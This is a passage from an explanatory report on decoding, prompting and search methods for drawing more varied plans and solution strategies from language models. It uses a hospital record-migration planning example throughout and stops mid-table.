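| TestCaseGen branches, Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 59.6% |
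| TestCaseGen branches, GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0% | 73.6% | 73.4% |

Diverse beam search beat repeated sampling at T = 1 in all six rows, but never by much. On Game of 24, it covered about one percentage point more of the kinds of solution, while the share of correct answers fell by two to three points. It did better on a third model, a small Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, where the number of dissimilar molecules rose from 5.2 to 6.7, though repeated sampling at T = 0.5 reached 6.1.

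Fang and colleagues also tested the generation of scientific ideas from a keyword, the closest of their tasks to planning. Language models scored the results from 1 to 10. Diverse beam search raised the diversity score from 4.00 to 4.08 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.22 to 6.31 for GPT-OSS-120B, but slightly lowered the quality score for both. Their version samples four continuations of every branch at T = 1 and then applies token penalties, so it is partly random and isn't quite the 2016 algorithm.

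Other tests disagree about how useful diverse beam search is. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Qwen-2.5-3B on reasoning, question-answering and translation tasks. Its coverage was often better than that of independent sampling and second only to that of the paper's own method. But *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which mainly used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, found that it did not match sampling-based methods when quality and variety of meaning both counted. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) used ten candidate answers to a question to estimate a model's uncertainty, and found that diverse beam search consistently did worse than plain beam search. Estimating uncertainty is a different aim from producing variety, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

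Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the tests score. A method can score well on coverage even if most of the variety it adds is useless. No test measured whole plans, and only the Game of 24 test grouped answers by something like strategy. On that evidence, the managers could expect at most a small gain over ordinary sampling.

### Penalties on meaning

A penalty that covers synonyms would also penalize "Start" after an earlier group has chosen "Begin". Suppose "Begin" and "Start" have a similarity of 0.9, and "Pilot" has a similarity of 0.1 to each. At λ = 2, group 2 now repeats "Begin", because "Start" is less likely and receives almost the same penalty. For group 3, the penalties from both earlier groups add up to 4 for "Begin", 3.6 for "Start" and only 0.4 for "Pilot", so "Pilot" has the highest score and the new strategy appears one group sooner than before.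 This works only because a single word is enough to identify the strategy.

Other decoders compare longer pieces of text. *Determinantal Beam Search* (Meister, Forster and Cotterell, 2021) scores a whole set of partial drafts at once instead of adding up penalties between groups. It still measures similarity by shared word sequences, so it mostly varies wording.

Shi and colleagues' decoder compares drafts by meaning. It runs several groups of beams and uses a small separate model to convert each partial draft, as a whole, into an embedding. Group 1 writes the most probable text. Each other group has its own random direction in the embedding space, at right angles to the rest, and scores higher for moving in that direction. This helps the groups separate early on, when the drafts are too short to differ much in meaning. As the drafts grow, the weight shifts to a penalty for closeness to the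 nearest other group. The decoder rejects extensions whose adjusted probability falls too far below that of group 1. With 25 samples, the decoder raised coverage by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the task. When Fang and colleagues tested it on Game of 24, it covered 63.4% of solution kinds for Qwen3-8B and 65.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, one or two points more than diverse beam search.

It's unclear whether such embeddings reflect strategy. Shi and colleagues sorted 100 answers to one mathematics problem into ten clusters by meaning. The 22 correct answers were spread over nine clusters, which they take as a sign of several valid lines of reasoning. The same pattern would appear if the clusters reflected layout and phrasing, which have little to do with whether an answer is right. This is a serious possibility, because Lee and colleagues found that measures of meaning match human judgements of approach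 poorly.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* draws a large pool of complete texts, computes their embeddings, and selects a subset of texts that are probable but dissimilar in their embeddings. For two texts of equal quality, the chance of selecting the pair is proportional to 1 − s², where s is the similarity of their embeddings. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 is nearly eight times as likely to be selected as a pair with a similarity of 0.95. Because this penalty applies only to finished texts, it can't force a wrong word into the middle of one.

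For ambiguous database questions, the method found a better balance than its baselines between covering the valid readings and avoiding wrong ones. On school mathematics, it increased variety but not the share of problems with a correct answer among the ten selected. At the most diverse setting, that share was 91.5%, compared with 92.5% for the best ordinary sampling, and the share of all answers that were correct fell from 68.2% to 50.2%. The method can also select only from what the model wrote, and for the database questions, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings on average.

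### Comparing the answers that branches lead to

Fang and colleagues think embeddings of the whole text fail because answers to one problem share so much structure and style. They drew 512 responses from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 Game of 24 problems and tested how well different representations separate the kinds of solution. They scored each representation by the chance that two responses of the same kind are more similar under it than two of different kinds, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Embeddings of the full response scored 0.57, while embeddings of the final answer alone scored 0.95.

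They also tested hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token. Averaged over the full response, these scored 0.58, and averaged over the final answer they scored 0.92. The difficulty is that an unfinished draft has no final answer. Their method, Answer Probing-Guided Tree Search, gets one early:

1. The model begins 16 branches of reasoning.
2. It writes four possible next steps for every branch, which gives 64 candidates.
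3. The program adds a phrase such as "The final answer is" to each candidate and has the model complete it. This is the probed answer.
4. It averages the hidden states of the probed answer's tokens and calculates the answer's perplexity, which is low when the model is confident.
5. It selects 16 candidates one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value, and goes back to step 2. After at most 15 rounds, the model finishes every remaining branch.

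The value of a candidate is:

value = 0.3 ÷ perplexity − 0.7 × similarity to the closest candidate already selected

The similarity term is zero for the first selection. Confidence, measured as 1 ÷ perplexity, stayed between 0.85 and 1.00 in the tests, so it can change the value by at most 0.045. A drop in similarity of about 0.064 outweighs that, so the search depends mainly on the differences between probed answers.

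The baselines included diverse beam search, Shi and colleagues' decoder, a method that has the model list solution concepts first, and one that alters the model's hidden states as it writes. The new search had the highest diversity score on every task for both main models. On Game of 24, it covered 69.1% of the kinds of solution with Qwen3-8B and 69.3% with GPT-OSS-120B, about seven points more than repeated sampling at T = 1. On TestCaseGen, Fang and colleagues report an average gain of over 5% in their text, but the scores in their table give about 2.5 points.

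The search's lead is smaller against stronger baselines. For GPT-OSS-120B on Game of 24, raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about two thirds of the gain, at nearly the same accuracy. The search also generates many more tokens. Repeated sampling with a matching token budget could produce 29 answers from Qwen3-8B instead of 16, and those covered 67.8%, 1.3 points less than the search. The search still leaves fewer answers to check, which matters when a person has to read each plan. For about five answers, though, repeated sampling with the same token budget did as well or slightly better, and five is a realistic number of plans for a hospital's managers to read.

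On the scientific ideas task, the search raised the diversity score from 4.00 to 4.19 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.22 to 6.44 for GPT-OSS-120B, and quality hardly changed. Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as mainly suited to reasoning tasks. A Game of 24 answer contains the whole solution in one line, but a plan has no such line, so someone would have to devise a probe for it, such as "In one sentence, this plan". That probe might well distinguish a weekend move from a ward-by-ward one.

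The search can also fail to produce any variety. For the numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6, which have five kinds of solution, all 16 answers were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2. Fang and colleagues found that changing the weight on diversity made no difference, because the model kept producing the same approach.

### Differences that the model does not represent

Answer probing judges a model's drafts by that model's own hidden states, so it may miss differences the model does not represent. If two drafts produce the same hidden states, no similarity score computed from those states can distinguish them. Different texts rarely produce exactly the same states, so the more likely problem is that an important difference changes the states too little to affect the score.

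A model may have the information even when one representation scores low. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, hidden states from the same model separated kinds of solution very well when taken from the answer, but barely better than chance when averaged over the full response. The choice of probe therefore matters. For the hospital, "This plan would fail if" might bring out a difference that "In one sentence, this plan" would miss.

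But no probe can bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. If the model has never learned that mismatched identifiers can ruin a migration, the search may treat a weekend plan that checks the identifiers in advance as a duplicate of one that doesn't. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their measure of quality, since a model's confidence may be unreliable where it has blind spots.

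There is little evidence so far that a separate embedding model registers anything the planning model misses, though it could in principle. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tried the writing model's own hidden states in place of a small outside embedder and found that the two performed about equally well in several settings, with no consistent advantage for the hidden states. The outside embedders also separated correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning only weakly. Both kinds of representation come from training on text that is unlikely to describe the state of one hospital's patient identifiers, so the managers would have to put that information in the prompt or check the plans against it themselves.

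## Strategies a model can write but seldom samples

If ten drafts from the hospital's model all propose a weekend move, the model may still be able to write a good ward-by-ward plan but begin one only 3% of the time, in which case the managers only need to ask differently. They need another source of plans if the model can't write any other kind of workable plan.

Repeated sampling is a slow way to find out whether a model cannot write a strategy or just seldom samples it. If a strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each draft, ten drafts will miss it about 99% of the time, and a thousand drafts will miss it about 37% of the time. A quicker test is to change how the same model arrives at a strategy, for example by having it list several ideas before it writes a plan. If good plans of a new kind then appear, the model could already write them. Experiments of this sort, mostly on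 mathematics and code, suggest that many models can write usable strategies they rarely sample, though the number varies a lot with the model and the task.

### Why training makes some strategies rare

One proposed cause is the taste of the people who rate answers. In preference training, raters compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar, typical text even when a less typical answer is equally good. They call this typicality bias. In its simplest form:

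rater's score = quality + α × log p(text)

Here p is the probability that the model gave the text before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training commonly maximises the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the earlier model. The ideal result of that training is a model in which

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

For texts of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving a formula of the same form as the temperature formula, with T = 1 ÷ (1 + α/β), but applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. A mild bias can therefore act like a very low temperature if β is small. Suppose the hospital's model opened with strategies A, B and C 65%, 21% and 14% of the time before preference training, and α/β is 2. If each strategy is treated as a single text and all three are equally good, the new probabilities are about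 96%, 3% and 1%. These match the hospital example, so a model that seems almost unable to propose B may have proposed it in about one draft in five before preference training.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. A model that favours typical replies gives the most typical plan when asked for one, but lists different plans when asked for a range, because such a list is the typical reply to that request. They reported more variety in creative writing with this prompt than with direct requests. The probabilities are only text generated by the model, so the managers shouldn't read "0.03" beside a plan as its chance of success.

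Typicality bias can't explain narrowing when a program gives the rewards. A program that checks mathematics, for example, gives every correct answer the same reward, whatever the approach. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still narrows the range of strategies. The model learns from its own samples, so a strategy with a small early lead appears more often, earns more reinforcement, and then appears more often still.

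The effect appears even in a simple model that has one adjustable score per strategy and learns in small steps that raise the average reward. At each step, a successful strategy's score rises in proportion to its probability multiplied by the share of drafts that still fail. Suppose strategy A starts at 50% and B at 30%, both always succeed, and the other 20% of drafts fail. By the time training has cut failures to 1%, A has risen to 78% and B has fallen to 21%. When failures reach 0.1%, A is at about 90% and B at about 10%. Both strategies earn the same reward, so A pulls ahead only because it started with a higher probability.

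Chance makes this worse in practice, because the rarer a strategy becomes, the less likely ordinary training is to bring it back. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 16 new answers per problem on each pass, and a strategy absent from such a batch gets no reinforcement from it. B would be absent from 61% of batches at a probability of 3%, and C from 85% at a probability of 1%.

To measure the narrowing, they built a benchmark called ModeBench, which has problems with many correct solutions in five domains. For each solution, a program checks whether it is correct and also identifies which one it is. For number puzzles and algebra, solutions count as different if they reach the same answer by different routes. For graph colouring (giving neighbouring points different colours) and for a constraint problem called Pantry, they count as different if the answers themselves differ, which is further from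 a difference in strategy. The score is the chance that two correct answers are different solutions:

chance of a difference = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

Each q is one solution's share of the correct answers. If all the plans from the hospital's model worked, the score would be about 0.08, so two drafts would use different strategies about one time in thirteen.

For the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, one for each pairing of three training methods with five domains. In the Python domain, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

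The best evidence for the feedback loop is an experiment by d'Aliberti and colleagues that tried to break it. They saved one example of each distinct correct solution found in training and regularly trained the model on the saved examples with equal weight. This meant that the saved set reinforced a solution found once as much as one found a hundred times. Accuracy and variety were both higher than with ordinary training, across three model sizes and all five domains. Only a developer can use this method, and it needs a program that can recognise a new correct solution, which nobody has for hospital plans.

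### Why high entropy can hide a single strategy

Developers often try to prevent this narrowing by rewarding entropy during training, on the theory that an uncertain model explores more. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual entropy measures are poor guides to useful exploration. Token entropy measures a model's average uncertainty about the next token as it writes a text. But correctness depends on the whole text, so a model can be uncertain at many steps and still produce only wrong solutions. Sequence entropy measures uncertainty over complete texts, but it does not distinguish correct texts from incorrect ones. Because a problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones, raising sequence entropy tends to spread probability over different mistakes.

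Differences in wording also inflate sequence entropy. Suppose a model always proposes a weekend move but makes 100 independent choices between two equally likely synonyms. Its sequence entropy is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. A second model has one fixed wording for each strategy and chooses evenly among A, B and C, so its entropy is only ln 3, or about 1.1. The first model's entropy is far higher, but its second draft would give the managers no new strategy.

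Fu and colleagues propose effective entropy, which sums −P(text) × log P(text) over correct texts only. Adding it to the training reward for two small models improved their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. On problems that models trained with and without the added reward both solved, those trained with it used more distinct strategies across the same number of correct answers.

Excluding wrong answers solves only one of the two problems, because a hundred rewordings of one correct solution still raise effective entropy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the chance of success with variety, and that counting strategies requires a separate test.

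### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

The most prominent claim about repetition concerns everyday requests, which are a more typical use of a language model than mathematics puzzles. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity of all pairs of answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company once produced an identical motto.

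Much of the measured similarity between answers to the same request comes from the request itself, whatever ideas the answers contain, as with the mathematics solutions that Lee and colleagues compared. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs from the whole collection.

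Some repetition remains after this correction. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Neither team collected answers from people, so the data can't show whether fifty human writers would have repeated one another less. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes part of the objection by saying that random pairs are only a reference for the scale.

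The two teams also disagree about an example in which models were asked for a metaphor about time. In Jiang and colleagues' test, most answers called time a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues' original claim that the answers formed two primary clusters. The current text of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, with many rarer comparisons, including a glacier and a calligrapher. They conclude that the answers have one dominant idea and a long tail of others. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

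How the rare comparisons arose matters more for planning than the number of clusters. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. The effective number of comparisons, the number of equally common options that would give the same entropy, was 6.23 for all the answers but 1.86 for those with a single metaphor. For the hospital's three strategies, it is about 1.2. So some models can write the unusual comparisons but rarely choose them when they give only one. Most of the answers with several metaphors came from five of the 15 models, so the evidence is weaker for the other ten.

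The right remedy depends on whether the model can already produce the alternatives. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p truncation with a high temperature, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They consider changes to training a crucial part of any solution, because other methods leave the work to users. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule is weak evidence about what else users can do. When they changed the prompt instead, the response embeddings reliably became more varied.

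This helps people who can edit a prompt but can't retrain a model, though more varied embeddings may partly reflect more varied wording. The dispute doesn't undermine the finding that one idea can dominate a model's answers, but it weakens the case that the model lacks the other ideas.

### Counting strategies

Counting strategies directly avoids having to interpret a similarity score, but it requires deciding when two solutions use different strategies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted strategies for 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They defined a strategy by its decisive step, so a different order of calculation didn't count as a new one. They took 217 reference strategies from solutions on Art of Problem Solving, a website for mathematics students. They then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to solve each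 problem in several distinct ways. Two language models classified the results, and people settled the disagreements.

All four models solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution, but none listed as many strategies as the website's users. Gemini came closest, with 184 valid strategies, and Claude listed the fewest, with 110. The models also found 50 strategies that were not in the reference set of users' strategies.

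Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise twice on 20 of the problems, and the total number of strategies found rose from 144 to 167 and then to 177. These totals appear to add together the four models' separate lists, since the 20 problems have only 55 reference strategies. If so, the models found an average of 1.8 strategies each per problem after one run, 2.1 after two and 2.2 after three.

A second run with the same prompt raised DeepSeek's total from 28 to 36 of the 55 reference strategies and GPT's from 28 to 34, so their first lists were incomplete. The gains then became smaller, and after three runs the best model, Gemini, had found 39. Three runs are too few to tell whether Gemini can't carry out the other 16 strategies or would list them in a later run.

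Asking for several strategies can also reduce quality. Claude solved 76 of the 80 problems when asked for one solution, but when asked for several, it gave at least one correct solution to only 69. If something similar happens with plans, the managers could get more approaches, but the best of them could be worse than a single requested plan. Asking for the ideas first and then for each plan separately might avoid this, because the model would not have to develop all the plans in one reply.

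Independent draws stop producing new answers sooner. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol on part of their benchmark. The Python problems have several hundred valid outputs on average, but the draws included only one to four of them per problem. A single output is less than a strategy, and most users would have no reason to want hundreds of them, but the result shows that a recent and very accurate model can return almost the same answer five hundred times. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone. Raising the temperature sometimes helped too, but made the answers somewhat less accurate.

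In sequential sampling, the model writes each candidate with the earlier ones in its context, so the candidates are no longer independent. Candidate i comes from P(candidate i | prompt, candidates 1 to i − 1) instead of P(candidate i | prompt). Suppose the hospital's model never repeats a strategy in a list but otherwise keeps the same odds. After A, it chooses B with probability 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75%, and C with probability 25%. A list of three then contains all three strategies, whereas independent drafting would take 100 drafts on average to produce the first C.

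Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, compared the two methods with DeepSeek-V3.1 at T = 1. They collected 500 candidates in each of three ways:

| Candidates per request | Requests | Distinct candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 |

The candidates were names of places in China, written as province, city and district. Kang and Zhang call them paths and use them as stand-ins for strategies. A place name is much easier to vary than a plan, since any other district will do. Still, asking for ten places at a time doesn't fully explain the gain, because the total would have been 10 instead of 80 if the model had returned the same ten places in every list.

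Kang and Zhang then trained a smaller model to find 20 hidden places, rewarding each correct name. With independent samples, training reinforced the first place the model found until it named nothing else. With sequential sampling, where each response listed 16 names, the model eventually covered 77% of the places. When they restarted training with sequential sampling from the model that had collapsed onto one place, coverage recovered, so that model could still produce other correct names when it had to avoid repeating itself. This is the clearest case here of answers that became improbable without being lost, although the task is very simple.

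For longer answers, Kang and Zhang have the model write short sketches of different methods in sequence, then develop each one separately. This keeps the prompt short and stops later solutions from borrowing steps from earlier ones. The managers could do the same by asking for five brief approaches in one request, then asking for a full plan for each approach in a separate request.

### Choosing an idea before writing

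A longer list of ideas is useful only if the model can carry them out. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (2024) introduced PlanSearch, the first well-known test of this. The model first writes observations about a programming problem, then combines different sets of them into solutions in ordinary language and turns each solution into code. Given 200 attempts per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote at least one correct program for 77.0% of the problems with PlanSearch, compared with 60.6% with repeated sampling.

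Such comparisons depend heavily on how good the repeated sampling is. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a later method in which one model proposes concepts, such as a theorem or a way to set up a problem, and another answers with those concepts in its prompt. The original comparison had used top-p at 0.5 for repeated sampling, which would discard everything except A at the hospital's fork. When both sides sampled more freely, the method's advantage disappeared in nearly all of 25 pairings of models. These models proposed only about one concept per problem, but a different model that proposed about three did no better.

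Repeated sampling could already solve most of these problems, so new ideas could add little. Labiad and colleagues then tried harder problems and changed the prompt so that the model listed up to ten specific concepts in one reply. The main test used 1,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They gave the model 128 new attempts at each problem, divided evenly among the concepts.

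| What the model was given with each problem | Problems solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra (repeated sampling) | 19.0% |
| General hints, such as splitting the problem into parts | 22.6% |
| Concepts meant for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Concepts from an untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the same 32B model | 33.8% |
| Concepts from a trained 7B model | 39.2% |

Failing 128 times doesn't prove a model can't solve a problem. In the first row, the model solved almost a fifth of the problems it had failed when given another 128 attempts and no help. The fifth row is the fairest test of whether the model had unused strategies, because the same model supplied both the concepts and the answers. Its own suggestions added 14.8 points.

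General hints and concepts for the wrong problem helped much less, so the gain didn't come merely from changing the prompt. To separate the effect of variety from the value of any single concept, Labiad and colleagues kept the total at 128 attempts but varied the number of concepts from the trained generator. The model solved 22.7% of the problems with one concept and 39.8% with ten, while the success rate of a single attempt stayed at a little over 2%. With ten concepts, attempts were less likely to repeat an approach that had failed.

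Some of the gain in the last row of the table comes from training, because Labiad and colleagues trained the small model to propose concepts that help the 32B model succeed. The small model's concepts beat the 32B model's own by 5.4 points. The 32B model could carry out these extra ideas but had not proposed them, at least not in the one list it wrote. A check found that only 0.44% of the small model's concepts gave away the answer.

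They also measured the diversity of the written reasoning by applying the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar items in a set, to embeddings of the text. Reasoning guided by concepts was more diverse than reasoning from repeated sampling, especially with the trained generator. The number of solved problems is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on embeddings.

Other models may benefit less from their own ideas. When Llama-3.3-70B used concepts it had written itself, the share of the same problems it solved rose from 26.2% to 28.9%. On a second set of hard problems, the share fell from 12.5% to 11.9%. The managers can't know in advance whether their model would benefit, but asking it for a list of approaches takes very little compute compared with drafting more plans.

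The experiment closest to organisational planning studied AI agents that do machine-learning research, proposing a design before they write and run the code. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025) measured how varied the model architectures were in the agents' early plans and found that agents with more varied plans tended to get better results. More capable models could be both more varied and more successful, which would explain this correlation, so the researchers also changed the agents' instructions to make their plans less varied, and performance fell.

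This ablation (a test that removes one part of a system) makes it more likely that variety itself helps, but the new instructions could have harmed the plans in other ways. The agents could also run their code and learn from the result, while a hospital can move its records only once.

### What new ideas leave unsolved

Given these results, the managers could reasonably ask for several approaches before a full plan. That would probably add B and C to the set much sooner than asking for more drafts or raising the temperature. A model that can carry out an unusual mathematical idea won't necessarily write a sound ward-by-ward plan, so someone would still have to compare the new plans with the familiar one.

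It is less certain that the new plans would fail in different situations. In the mathematics tests, each problem is a fixed situation, and a new idea helps if it works where the old ones failed. Even with concepts from the trained generator, all 128 attempts failed on about 61% of the hard problems. We can't tell from coverage whether those attempts made different mistakes or shared one false belief, and further ideas would help only if the mistakes were different.

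A model can also repeat itself without failing. In one set of graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, although 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. The repetition did no harm because the rules stayed fixed. If a new rule forbade one of the colours at a particular vertex, many of the identical answers would fail together.

Asking for different approaches would guard the hospital against an outage but not against mismatched identifiers. A model told to avoid repeating approaches may also leave out the version of A that checks the identifiers first. If the managers knew about the mismatch, they could ask for that version directly. If they didn't, they could ask the model to list ways the migration might fail before it lists strategies. The experiments above varied ideas for solving a problem, and none tested whether listing possible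 failures leads to plans that fail in different situations.

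## How novelty search and quality-diversity search build a set of plans

An evolutionary search builds up a set of different plans over many replies, instead of requesting several approaches in one reply. A program stores a few plans, picks one, has the model write an altered version, and stores the new version if it meets the search's criterion. Novelty search keeps a plan if it is unlike the plans already found, while quality-diversity search keeps a plan if it is the best of its kind so far. Both methods are older than language models that can draft a usable plan, and researchers first tried them on simulated robots and small neural networks.

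### Rewarding novelty alone

Most evolutionary searches score candidates by how close they come to a goal and use the highest scorers as parents of the next generation. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that such a score can lead a search into a dead end. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens as the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction, so a search that rewards pulling them apart would discard the move that works.

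Something similar could happen with the hospital's plans. An evaluator might give a polished weekend plan 7 out of 10 and a rough first draft of a ward-by-ward plan 4. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring plans would discard the ward-by-ward draft and keep improving weekend plans, even if a few revisions could have raised the draft's score to 9.

Novelty search ignores the goal when it chooses parents. It gives every candidate a behaviour descriptor, a short list of features that records what the candidate does, and rewards descriptors that are far from the others:

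novelty of a candidate = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) ÷ k

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances from the candidate to its k nearest neighbours, which can come from the current generation or the archive. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, so later candidates score low on novelty if they return to places the search has already visited.

Suppose the hospital's managers rate each plan from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on two features, the number of stages in the move and the number of days both record systems are in use. Strategy A, the weekend move, is (1, 1). Strategy C, which runs both systems for a month, is (1, 3), and the ward-by-ward strategy B is (3, 3). Suppose also that the collection holds three weekend plans and one version of C, and that k is 3. A fourth weekend plan has three neighbours at distance zero, so its novelty is 0. The first ward-by-ward plan is 2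 away from C and about 2.83 away from each weekend plan, so its novelty is about 2.55. It would get the same score even if it were a hopeless plan, because the formula doesn't include quality.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that had to navigate a maze. Some dead ends came close to the goal, so a search that rewarded closeness tended to get stuck in them. Novelty search used the place where the robot stopped as its descriptor. Every comparison used the same underlying evolutionary algorithm and settings.

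| Hard maze | What the search rewarded | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Stopping somewhere new | 39 of 40 |
| Closed | Stopping close to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Closed | Nothing (random choice of parents) | 4 of 40 |
| Closed | Stopping at a new distance from the goal | 11 of 40 |
| Two walls removed | Stopping somewhere new | 5 of 100 |
| Two walls removed | Stopping close to the goal | 2 of 100 |

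In the closed maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search succeeded because the robot soon ran out of easy places to stop and had to get round the walls to reach new ones, including the goal. In the open maze, which had two fewer walls, the robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty space outside, so novelty search lost nearly all of its advantage. Plans are more like the open maze, because a model can produce endless new combinations of stages and dates, most of which no hospital would consider.

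The fourth row of the table shows how much the results depend on the descriptor. If the descriptor is distance from the goal, two robots in opposite corners count as identical when they are equally far from it, which hides some of the intermediate steps that lead to a solution. Recording position coarsely did much less harm. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid and treated all stopping places in one square as the same, the search still worked with only four squares. The worst grid, with 16 squares, needed about three times as many attempts as a search that used exact positions. A descriptor can therefore be crude if the candidates it groups together are alike.

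### One best candidate for each kind

Quality-diversity search uses the score again, but each candidate competes only with similar ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a widely used version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses the features and divides each into ranges, which together form a grid. Each cell holds at most one candidate, the highest-scoring one found so far in those ranges, and the filled cells make up the archive.

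1. The program creates some random candidates, measures the features and score of each, and puts it in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks a filled cell at random, and the candidate there becomes the parent.
3. It makes an altered copy of the parent, or combines two parents.
4. It measures the features and score of this offspring.
5. If the matching cell is empty, or holds a candidate with a lower score, the offspring goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.
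6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used its budget.

If an offspring lands in a different cell from its parent, the parent stays in its own cell. Mouret and Clune took the idea of local competition from an earlier algorithm by Lehman and Stanley, who had compared a single contest for all candidates to racing bacteria against bears.

MAP-Elites is simpler than novelty search because it looks up one cell for each candidate instead of comparing the candidate with its neighbours. Its search effort is also easy to track, because every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent.

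Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs, it filled more of the grid than random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm and Lehman and Stanley's local-competition algorithm. It also found the best single network, even though the conventional algorithm optimised only for performance. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of a few successful networks. Most parents came from nearby cells, but whole lineages often crossed distant parts of the grid, so an odd design in one region could become the ancestor of a good design in another. They call the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments, so the exact margins are tentative.

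A small study of one search variant suggests that picking parents at random, which gives weak candidates the same chance of offspring as strong ones, works better than strongly favouring high scorers. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences for high-scoring parents on a simulated walking robot, using a variant without a grid. The main measure was the QD-Score, the sum of the scores of all stored candidates, which rises when the archive gains members or its members improve. A moderate preference for strong parents made no difference. A strong preference cut the QD-Score by 44% with a smaller archive and by 64% with a larger one, mainly because variety was lost.

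### The hospital's archive

Suppose the hospital's managers divide each of their two features into three ranges and start with one plan for each strategy. An evaluator scores the plans out of 10.

| | Both systems in use for 0–2 days | 3–14 days | 15 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stage | A: 7 | empty | C: 6 |
| 2–5 stages | empty | empty | empty |
| 6 stages or more | empty | empty | B: 5 |

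Three of the nine cells are full, and the QD-Score is 18. Each of the three plans has a one in three chance of becoming the next parent. In repeated sampling, only 3% of the model's drafts would have opened with B.

The program happens to pick B, and the model writes a faster version that moves one ward a day for 12 days. The evaluator gives it 4 because staff would have little time to deal with problems between moves. This would be the lowest score in the archive, but the cell for six or more stages and 3–14 days is empty, so the program adds the plan, raising the QD-Score to 22.

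The program then picks this new plan as the parent. The model writes a version that starts with the smallest ward and waits a week before each further move. This version has 12 stages and keeps both systems in use for 11 weeks, so it belongs in the same cell as B. It replaces B because it scores 6 and B scores 5. The QD-Score rises to 23, and the improvement came from changing the lowest-scoring plan in the archive.

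A third offspring is the version of the weekend move that checks the patient identifiers a month ahead, and it belongs in the same cell as A. The evaluator has no information about mismatched identifiers and gives it 6, because the check takes staff time. A has 7, so the program discards the only plan so far that would have worked despite the mismatch.

After enough rounds, the archive might look like this:

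| | Both systems in use for 0–2 days | 3–14 days | 15 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
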